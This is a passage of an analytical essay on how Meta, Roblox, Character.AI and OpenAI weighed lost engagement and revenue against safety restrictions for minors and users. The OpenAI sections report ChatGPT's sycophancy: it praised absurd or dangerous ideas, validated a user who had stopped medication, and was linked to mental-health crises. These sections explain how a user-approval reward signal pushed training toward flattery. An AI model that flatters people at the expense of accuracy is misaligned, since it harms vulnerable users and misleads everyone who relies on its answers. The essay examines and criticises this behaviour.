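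Meta's analysts valued a 13-year-old who joins Facebook at $350. At that value, losing 1.5 million teenagers every year would eventually cost Meta roughly $525 million a year, or 0.6% of its 2020 revenue of $86 billion. The true loss could be larger, because this estimate leaves out friends who might follow them elsewhere and lower use among the teenagers who stayed, but Meta could probably still have afforded it.

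The forecast of losing teenagers may have worried Meta mainly because the company believed its future depended on them, and less because of revenue in the next few years. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a statement by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes an internal document from as late as 2024: "Acquiring new teen users is mission critical to the success of Instagram." Meta had also described TikTok as "an existential threat", according to the districts' brief.

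The Tech Oversight Project says the estimate of 1.5 million was the underlying reason Meta left minors unprotected. The order of events supports this, since Meta's leaders asked about growth, got a discouraging answer and delayed. Much the same happened a year later. But the plaintiffs chose the quotations, and Meta may have had other objections. For example, some teenagers want an audience and would have disliked the new default.

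### From the 2021 default to Teen Accounts

In 2021 Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries. It also stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. Teenagers who already had accounts only got a notification encouraging them to switch to private. According to After Babel, nearly every team at Meta except the growth team had been pressing for the change. TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private that January, so Instagram no longer had to worry that its main rival would stay more open.

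Critics fairly call the 2021 version watered down, but its coverage grew over time. Anyone aged 13 to 15 in the summer of 2024 had been 12 or younger three years before, so those who gave their real age and waited until they were allowed to join must have signed up under the new default. The Tech Oversight Project is therefore wrong to say that Meta only began introducing privacy by default in 2024. Still, the gradual approach did nothing for a 14-year-old who had joined in 2020 and ignored the notification.

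In a July 2021 Meta survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Most of the teenagers surveyed must have joined before the new default existed, so the survey can't support After Babel's inference that the default made little difference. It does show how common the problem was when Instagram chose to leave existing accounts unchanged.

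Later figures are worse for Meta. An internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow" feature had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. In 2023, according to the brief, the same feature recommended nearly two million minors to "adult groomers" over three months, and 22% of these recommendations, more than 400,000, led to a follow request. Teenagers with private accounts can refuse such requests, but Instagram would have protected them better by not recommending them to these adults. This might not have reduced engagement much, since presumably few teenagers valued these recommendations.

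In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit what teenagers see and who can contact them. *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta's reply to the lawsuits, presents the accounts as evidence that the company puts safety ahead of growth. It says such restrictions "may hurt our bottom line" and aren't always popular with teenagers, but are right. It also accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of cherry-picking quotations to create a misleading story.

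Meta's account and the plaintiffs' conflict less than either side suggests. In 2024 Meta accepted much the same risk to growth that it had refused to accept in 2019 and 2020. Its own argument that private accounts could hurt growth makes the plaintiffs' explanation for the delay more believable.

It is unclear how much engagement Meta lost through Teen Accounts. Meta reported that teenagers placed in them saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight, but it gave no figures. Teenagers who used Instagram less at night may have used it more after school. Comparing them with a holdout group not placed in Teen Accounts would show whether total time and retention had fallen.

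Critics also dispute the benefit of Teen Accounts. Between March and July 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the accounts' safety features. They judged 64% to be ineffective or no longer available, according to After Babel. Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and those adults could then message them. The tests didn't measure how often teenagers came to harm. A restriction that is easy to get around will probably reduce engagement less than one that works, so even if Meta lost little engagement through Teen Accounts, it might have lost more with a stricter version.

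### Roblox puts chat behind an age check

On Roblox, people play games made by other users and talk to one another while they play. The company earns most of its money by selling a virtual currency called Robux. Its main sales measure is bookings, which counts users' spending when they pay. Revenue spreads the same money over about 27 months, so it can keep growing long after users have started to spend less.

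Few large companies depend on children as much as Roblox does. Of the daily users whose age it had checked by the end of January 2026, 35% were under 13 and 38% were between 13 and 17. Chat can endanger these children by giving adults a way to approach them. S&P Global (2026) noted that the age checks followed multiple lawsuits over child safety.

Roblox announced in its *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that everyone who wanted to chat would have to let software estimate their age from their face. It would also limit chat between adults and minors who didn't know each other in real life. Roblox warned that this might reduce engagement in the short term but expected the long-term benefits to outweigh the loss. It introduced the checks in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in late 2025, and everywhere else by early January 2026. People who skipped the check could keep playing but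 couldn't chat.

The results below come from Roblox's shareholder letters and, for the last quarter, from Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

| Quarter | Daily active users | Change on a year earlier | Change in bookings on a year earlier | Daily users age-checked | Forecast for 2026 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 152 million | +70% | +70% | Not yet required | None yet |
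| Q4 2025 | 144 million | +69% | +63% | 45% (end of January) | $8.28–8.55 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 132 million | +35% | +43% | 51% | $7.33–7.60 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 123 million | +10% | +8% | 57% | Withdrawn |
| Q3 2026 | 138 million | −9% | −12% | 64% | None |

At first the loss looked small. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put it at around five percentage points of engagement growth and fewer points of bookings growth. Most of the lost hours came from people who had not been very engaged. Roblox was increasingly confident that improvements such as matching players by age could eventually raise engagement above its old level.

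Three months later the estimate had risen sharply. Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) described "greater-than-expected headwinds" from the checks, and the company cut its forecast of bookings growth for the year from 22–26% to 8–12%, a reduction of about $950 million at the midpoint. Roblox explained that users who hadn't been checked couldn't chat, those who had were also chatting less, and fewer new users were joining.

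Two people can chat only if both have completed an age check, which may be why Roblox underestimated the loss. If 45% of users had completed the check, and they were a random mix of users, only 20% of pairs could chat (0.45 × 0.45). At 64% it would be 41% of pairs, and at Roblox's long-term goal of 90% it would be 81%. Friends may do the check together, which would raise these figures, while the rules separating age groups lower them. Someone who completed the check on the first day could still have far fewer people to chat with.

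The fall in sign-ups had a delayed effect, because someone who doesn't join in February won't buy Robux in August. Roblox's management said that weak sign-ups would hold back bookings for the rest of the year, according to remarks quoted in *Roblox 1Q'26* (2026) on the investor's blog MBI Deep Dives. When Facebook sent fewer notifications, it lost visits at once and then gradually regained them. Roblox's loss instead grew after the first few weeks, so a short launch test would have greatly understated the cost of the age checks.

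Investors reacted badly, though not only to the age checks:

| Results published | What investors learned | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Losses would grow in 2026, and safety rules might reduce engagement | More than 15% |
| April 2026 | Roblox had cut its forecast because of the age checks | Almost 22% before the market opened |
| October 2026 | Bookings and daily users had fallen, and bookings would fall again | 9%, then 19%, in after-hours trading |

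CUNY (2025) attributed the first of these falls to the warning about losses, and Quartz (2026) reported the fall that followed the forecast cut. *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that the shares were down 9% soon after the results came out in October 2026, and Mobilegamer.biz reported the larger drop the next morning.

### How much of the fall came from the age checks

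TSOH Investment Research (2026), in *Roblox*, noted that daily users had fallen year over year for the first time, and that bookings had fallen further than ever before. The age checks probably don't explain all of this, because 2025 was a very unusual year. Two games, *Grow a Garden* and *Steal a Brainrot*, each had more people playing at once than all of Roblox had at its 2024 peak. The summer's hits had started to decline by October 2025, and daily users fell by more than seven million in the fourth quarter, before age checks had reached most of the world. Even after these declines, Roblox had about 55% more daily users in the third quarter of 2026 than two years earlier.

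Russia banned Roblox in December 2025 and allowed it again in June 2026. Roblox (2026) estimated that the ban reduced annual growth in daily users by about three percentage points in the second quarter, which is three to four million people.

In April 2026 Roblox also began basing its game recommendations on 28 days of player behavior instead of seven. The new system favors games that people are likely to keep playing, even if those games earn less per hour. Roblox was accepting lower sales now in the hope of keeping users longer, as Facebook had done with notifications. Spending by younger players fell more than Roblox had expected. Roblox had also stopped selling passes that work across several games, which lowered sales a little more.

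Roblox already knew about the Russian ban when it made its original forecast in February. On a call that month, Roblox (2026) told analysts that the forecast didn't assume another hit as big as the two from 2025. So neither the ban nor the lack of a new hit can explain why it lowered the forecast in April. The company attributed the cut to the age checks, which is probably mostly right.

Roblox may not be entirely right to blame the loss on age checks. In April it had warned that experiments with its recommendations would also reduce bookings for a while. It had assumed, too, that people who arrived during the boom of 2025 would stay and spend like its established users. If that was too optimistic, some of the loss would have happened anyway. Roblox also has some reason to prefer the age-check explanation, because it makes the company look responsible.

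Other causes mattered more after April. Management had expected bookings to grow slightly in the second half of the year, even after accounting for the age checks. Instead they fell 12% in the third quarter, and Roblox expected a fall of 10–15% in the fourth. Adding up the quarters gives bookings of about $6.9 billion for 2026, roughly $1.5 billion less than the original forecast, and the April cut to the forecast accounts for $950 million of the difference. Roblox blamed most of the later shortfall on fading hits and the new recommendations. That fits the figures fairly well, because daily users started to rise again in the third quarter, as management had predicted, and more of them could chat.

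The age checks therefore probably cost Roblox somewhat less than $950 million in 2026, or up to 11% of the bookings it had expected. Even half of that would be a much larger share of income than the 1.0% Instagram lost in its test of hidden like counts. Roblox could make a more exact estimate by comparing Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, where it started the checks early, with similar countries that did not yet have them. Its letters give the share of users checked in those three countries, about 60% by the end of January, but not how their use changed.

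### What Roblox softened and what it kept

Roblox kept the age check for chat after seeing the loss it caused. In June 2026 it also introduced restricted accounts for younger users. Children aged 5 to 8 now get only the mildest games, with chat off by default. Those aged 9 to 15 get a wider choice of games and can chat with trusted friends and people of a similar age. Anyone whose age hasn't been checked gets a restricted account without chat. Roblox had told shareholders to expect a further short-term loss from these changes, and said in July that the loss so far matched its expectations.

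Roblox did make the restrictions less burdensome. In some countries, including Indonesia, it changed the requirements for parents' consent, and more people then completed the age check. It introduced "Quick Words", which are ready-made messages, and "Global Chat", which lets people playing the same game on different servers chat. By June users were sending an average of 30 million Global Chat messages a day. The number of games open to the restricted accounts grew by nearly half, to about 30,000.

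Ready-made messages seem a good compromise, because they let children coordinate a game without letting adults ask for an address. Global Chat deserves more caution, since it puts each player in touch with more strangers. Its safety depends on how well the software estimates ages and keeps the age groups apart.

Roblox had commercial reasons to keep its age checks. It wanted more adult players, who spend more, and knowing players' ages helps it choose games for them. The law also limited its options. In the first quarter of 2026 it set aside $57 million for settlements with American states, and a $12 million agreement with Nevada required age checks across the United States, according to WN Hub's *Roblox announces robust growth for the first quarter* (2026). By the time Roblox knew the full cost, it could not easily have dropped the checks in the United States, its most valuable market. But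 it had announced them months before, and it kept them in other countries too.

We know much less about the benefit. Roblox has reported how many people it has checked and how many messages they send, but not whether fewer adults are approaching children. It believes that many friends who play together talk on other apps, which may be less safe. If the age checks pushed more conversations onto those apps, Roblox could have lost sales without protecting the children involved. In August 2026, two US senators asked the company for documents, which they defined to include financial models and board minutes (Hawley and Durbin, 2026, *Hawley Durbin Letter to Roblox*). Such records might show what Roblox expected the checks to cost and to achieve.

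### Character.AI closes its main product to minors

Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, a limit it planned to lower gradually. Minors could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company soon added interactive fiction, in which users make choices in a story instead of chatting freely.

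Character.AI's restriction was more drastic than Instagram's or Roblox's because it took away what most people came for. A teenager with a private Instagram account can still use nearly all of Instagram, and a child who skips Roblox's age check can still play.

Character.AI had been facing lawsuits for a year when it banned minors from open-ended chat. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversation with one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Before the ban, Character.AI had tried milder measures, including a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. When it announced the ban, it cited news reports and questions from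 regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

Character.AI estimated that about 10% of its users were under 18. If teenagers chatted as much as adults, the company was giving up at most about 10% of its use, but if they chatted twice as long, their share would have been 18%. It probably lost a smaller share of its revenue, because teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription. The 10% estimate was based largely on the ages users gave, however, and when Roblox began checking ages, it found that its users were younger than they had claimed. Character.AI may therefore have had more teenagers to lose than it thought, or it may have lost fewer than it should have because some kept passing as adults.

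Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, said he expected some teenagers to leave. The size of the loss is hard to establish because the company is private and doesn't have to publish quarterly figures, and a change in its total number of users would also reflect everything else that happened to chatbots in 2026. The case is good evidence that a company will close its main product to a group of users, though it gives little indication of how much the company lost by doing so.

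### Why Meta waited

Lawsuits explain the timing best. In 2019 and 2020 Meta faced little legal risk from leaving teenagers' accounts public, and juries only began to find against it years later. Roblox and Character.AI acted after families had sued them. Meta made its broader change in 2024, about a year after dozens of states had sued it over harm to young users. It still depended on teenagers and competed with TikTok, so the growing legal threat is a likely reason it changed course. But Instagram introduced its partial default in 2021, before those suits, so pressure from staff and TikTok's example probably mattered too.

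Lawsuits also threaten a small company more than a large one. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for $6 million, which Meta takes in as revenue in about 16 minutes. A few judgments of that size could have ruined a start-up like Character.AI, and the trials would have frightened off investors and adult users. Character.AI also had a weaker defence than Instagram, because its own software had produced the words that the families complained about.

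A company's dependence on young users only partly explains its decisions about restricting them. Character.AI fits the theory that companies restrict minors when they have few to lose, since it could lose every teenager and keep about nine-tenths of its users. But Roblox depended on minors far more than Instagram did, and it still restricted them. Perhaps a company can depend on children so heavily that neglecting their safety would threaten its business. Parents decide whether a seven-year-old may use Roblox and often pay for the Robux, whereas a 15-year-old can usually join Instagram without asking anyone. Roblox therefore had much more to fear from losing parents' trust.

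Meta was probably more cautious because teenagers had many alternatives to Instagram. In 2019 a teenager who found Instagram dull could move to TikTok or Snapchat and find many of the same friends there. Roblox was better protected from competitors. About 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use it daily, according to figures from its chief executive, David Baszucki, and a player who leaves also gives up particular games and the items they have bought. Players could move their conversations to another app and keep playing on Roblox. Character.AI had many rivals, including other companion apps and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it still gave up its teenage users. It had less reason to care where they went because it had so few of them and had several lawsuits to settle.

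## ChatGPT's flattering model and what replaced it

Character.AI could remove teenagers from its main product and keep most of its users, but OpenAI couldn't solve its problem by excluding a group, because the problem was how ChatGPT talked to everyone. In early 2025 the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version within days and introduced a less warm model that summer. It then restored some of the warmth after users protested and competition grew.

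This case has the fullest record of any such decision at an AI company. The record comes mainly from OpenAI's own explanations and from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### How approval becomes flattery

During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a chatbot writes answers to prompts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened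 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
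|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two engineers separately raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, neither would see any harm in it. Combining their changes would bring the weight to 0.4, and training would start to reward flattery. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model flattering.

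A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer at the time. If the answer praised a business plan and the business fails a year later, hardly anyone will go back and press thumbs-down. People may also fail to notice that a pleasing answer is wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival lab, that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption. Software trained to predict human preferences sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception above a correct one. This is indirect evidence about people, but scores from such software are often used to train chatbots.

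People may return to a chatbot like this because it is available at any hour, will discuss their problems for as long as they like and calls their ideas brilliant. Few friends offer all of that, and a friend might point out a flaw in an idea, such as a business plan with no customers.

### The update that did well in user tests

By April 2025 OpenAI's product team was paying close attention to daily and weekly retention and preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in a launch test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

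OpenAI also had a team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone and tried out each version by talking to it. Its members thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. OpenAI's published rules for the model prohibited sycophancy, but its release process had no formal test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The people deciding on the launch therefore had numbers in favour of HH and only an impression against it, and they released it. Managers at Meta were in a similar position when they could measure lost sessions but not improved well-being.

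OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users quickly began posting examples of absurd flattery. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law lists one in which ChatGPT praised a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

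OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it knew people were more likely to come back to, which counts in its favour. The size of the difference is not public. But OpenAI gave up only a gain it had enjoyed for a few days, and keeping the version would have brought more ridicule. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Roblox's decision to keep age checks after they had cut its sales.

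It is also unclear whether HH would have kept its advantage. Test users had liked it, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it almost at once. Perhaps people enjoyed the praise until they learned that everyone else was getting it too, or perhaps most people still liked HH and only a minority complained. OpenAI could have settled this by keeping a small holdout group on HH for several months, but knowingly exposing people to a model that encouraged delusions would have been hard to defend.

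The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, but GPT-4o remained the default until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count doesn't measure how many crises the chatbot caused, since some people would have become ill anyway. Still, OpenAI had identified flattery as a danger in April, so it had a strong reason to check for it in the version it restored.

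### The August promise and the cooler GPT-5

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI announced that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, because the user got what they came for. OpenAI does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

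The promise was therefore narrower than it sounded. OpenAI depended heavily on subscriptions, and subscribers on a flat monthly price pay the same whether they use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day or two hours. Longer conversations need more computing, so giving up some of that time could even save OpenAI money. Retention was what mattered commercially, and HH had done better on it. Users can return because the last answer was useful or because they miss being admired.

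OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its safety researchers had suggested them after a study published in March, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea "fell by the wayside" for months, until reports of severe harm arrived. The reminder appears by default, but one of its two buttons is "Keep chatting", so it probably reduces use about as little as TikTok's passcode prompt did.

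GPT-5, released later in August, was a more substantial change. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still had trouble recognising harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

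Many users disliked GPT-5. They found it colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5, but soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI later wrote that some of these subscribers needed time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

This was a partial retreat, since free users still got the safer model and subscribers got the old one only if they chose it. But if OpenAI believed GPT-4o was bad for vulnerable people, it had little reason to think those people weren't subscribers. The most attached users were surely among the most likely to pay to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

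### "Code Orange"

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to the company's internal chat.

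ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 5% was at least ten million people. The goal doesn't mean that OpenAI had lost 5% of its users because of GPT-5's manner. ChatGPT was still growing. Willison (2025) quotes Turley as expecting 700 million weekly users in early August, and it had 800 million by the autumn. A cooler model might have slowed that growth, but so might better rival products, and OpenAI has published no comparison that separates the two. The memo is mainly useful as evidence that managers thought a safer model was hurting their numbers. They responded by setting a target for the same kind of number that had helped HH win approval in April.

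In the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after withdrawing HH, had promised a choice of personalities in April. It said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million people, so the change wasn't simply a reaction to competition.

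A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, because it can be friendly and still tell someone that their business plan is weak. But while Instagram's setting for hiding like counts let a few worried users opt in to a protection, ChatGPT's warmth setting lets users opt in to more affection from a machine, and those who want it may be the ones most at risk.

### The end of GPT-4o and the erotic mode

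OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and gives two reasons: newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That percentage understates the model's popularity, because most users weren't subscribers and couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

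Some people took the loss of GPT-4o badly. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes their attempts to recreate it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but left it available to outside developers.

The second removal was easier for OpenAI than the first. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o without warning and offered a model that many people found cold. Six months later, it gave two weeks' notice and had a warmer replacement, and very few people still used GPT-4o. This suggests a practical way for a company to withdraw something harmful that its users love, but the people most attached to GPT-4o could keep using it during those six months.

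In March 2026 OpenAI put its planned erotic mode for ChatGPT on indefinite hold, after two delays and objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Altman had defended the plan in October 2025 by arguing that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*), and in January 2026 the company was still describing progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

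OpenAI's explanations for pulling back from its plan for explicit chats point to different motives. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which would suggest restraint. TechSpot reports that it was refocusing on other products, the reason it had also given for closing its video app, Sora. Both explanations may be true, but investors also objected, so the decision may have protected OpenAI's finances as well as its users. OpenAI could still revive the plan.

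Of these decisions, withdrawing HH and replacing GPT-4o as the default lasted best. GPT-5's cooler tone lasted about two months before Altman promised a friendlier chatbot. OpenAI kept the changes that removed behaviour that had become embarrassing or that few people still wanted, and softened the one that many users were complaining about.

OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when user tests looked good. This could matter more than any single withdrawal, because testers' concerns would outweigh good metrics in later release decisions. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that outsiders had no way to verify whether OpenAI had made the changes it promised.

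### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says it applies automatically to users who give an age in that range or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. It limits content about suicide, self-harm and romance, and offers a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. The chatbot is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

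OpenAI was responding to much the same danger as Character.AI, but it continued to let teenagers chat and tried to make the conversations safer. It had many young users to lose. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used.

The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all, on accounts with the new features. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four cases where testers thought it should have. Some protections had got worse since the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until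 it was safer.

ChatGPT's teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep a conversation going, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. But it kept other phrases that invited users to stay, even when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. Dropping the questions probably shortened some conversations, so OpenAI may have given up a little use, though it has published no figure for this.

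OpenAI disputed the test, as *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports. The institute's testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking can take several hours and that much of the testing happened before it was complete. The testers did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on an account's history. Those accounts would also have had time to finish linking, so the result fits either explanation. Repeating the test on new accounts two days after linking them would show which explanation is right.

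OpenAI's objection doesn't explain the missed referrals, which didn't depend on a parent's account. The company responded to that finding by saying it was now showing crisis hotlines to under-18s more often, but it could be doing so and still be missing a quarter of the cases that need one.

Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety, so it has some reason to judge harshly, but it had praised GPT-5 a year earlier. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the group also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, which would if anything encourage it to be lenient.

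The largest gap may be in who gets the protections. The institute registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT, over many days, that the user was 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. Some caution is reasonable because an adult shouldn't lose features over a joke about being 13. But teenagers who lie about their age when signing up are probably also more likely to want what the teen version restricts.

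### Whether people do better with less ChatGPT

OpenAI first studied emotional well-being in autumn 2024, in a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited another 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The chatbot's lifelike voice made no difference to people's well-being, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

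This result has the same weakness as most research on social media, since lonely people may have more to say to ChatGPT. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of Character.AI users, has a similar problem. It surveyed 1,182 users and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for dropouts can't fully make up for losing nearly two-thirds of the sample.

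An experiment that randomly assigns people to give up chatbots avoids the problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

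Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which is about as large as the effect of leaving Facebook on well-being. The group also reported more in-person contact (up 0.18) and more social support (up 0.10). Two weeks after the experiment, when they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working didn't change significantly.

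The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Studies that just manage to detect a small effect tend to exaggerate it. Participants also knew which group they were in. About 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the control group had dropped out by the end, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. An analysis that adjusted for the difference in dropout gave similar results.

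The study's participants mostly used AI for ordinary tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. The experiment ran between May and July 2026, months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. So if AI assistants make people slightly lonelier, a less flattering model won't entirely fix it, because part of the effect comes from people asking a useful chatbot questions they would otherwise have asked someone else.

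Sycophancy may add to this. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, which concluded that sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If so, flattery could raise a chatbot's retention partly by making dealing with people less attractive, and the company would see only that its users kept coming back.

There is less direct evidence on whether people still prefer flattery after using a flattering model for a while. OpenAI's test of HH, probably the largest relevant experiment, found that users preferred it, at least briefly. A better experiment would give people a flattering or a candid model for several months, then describe the difference to them and ask which they wanted to keep. That would measure their considered judgement, which thumbs-up ratings and return visits can't.

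### Subscriptions and advertising

AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertising on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-priced Go plan in February 2026. This made OpenAI's promise not to pursue time spent more expensive to keep. Before the ads, a free user's long conversation only cost OpenAI money. Now it can also earn money, so the product team has a reason to want the follow-up questions that OpenAI mostly removed for teenagers.

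In December 2025 Altman declared a "Code Red" over competition from Google and postponed OpenAI's ads so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). That decision protected retention, which flattery can raise even without advertising.

Anthropic has pledged to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. The pledge removes one reason to prolong conversations, and users can easily see whether the company keeps it. But it does much less to prevent sycophancy, because Anthropic still needs subscribers to renew. OpenAI approved HH ten months before it put ads in ChatGPT, based on ratings and return visits that any subscription business would have welcomed.

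## How rivals change the price of restraint

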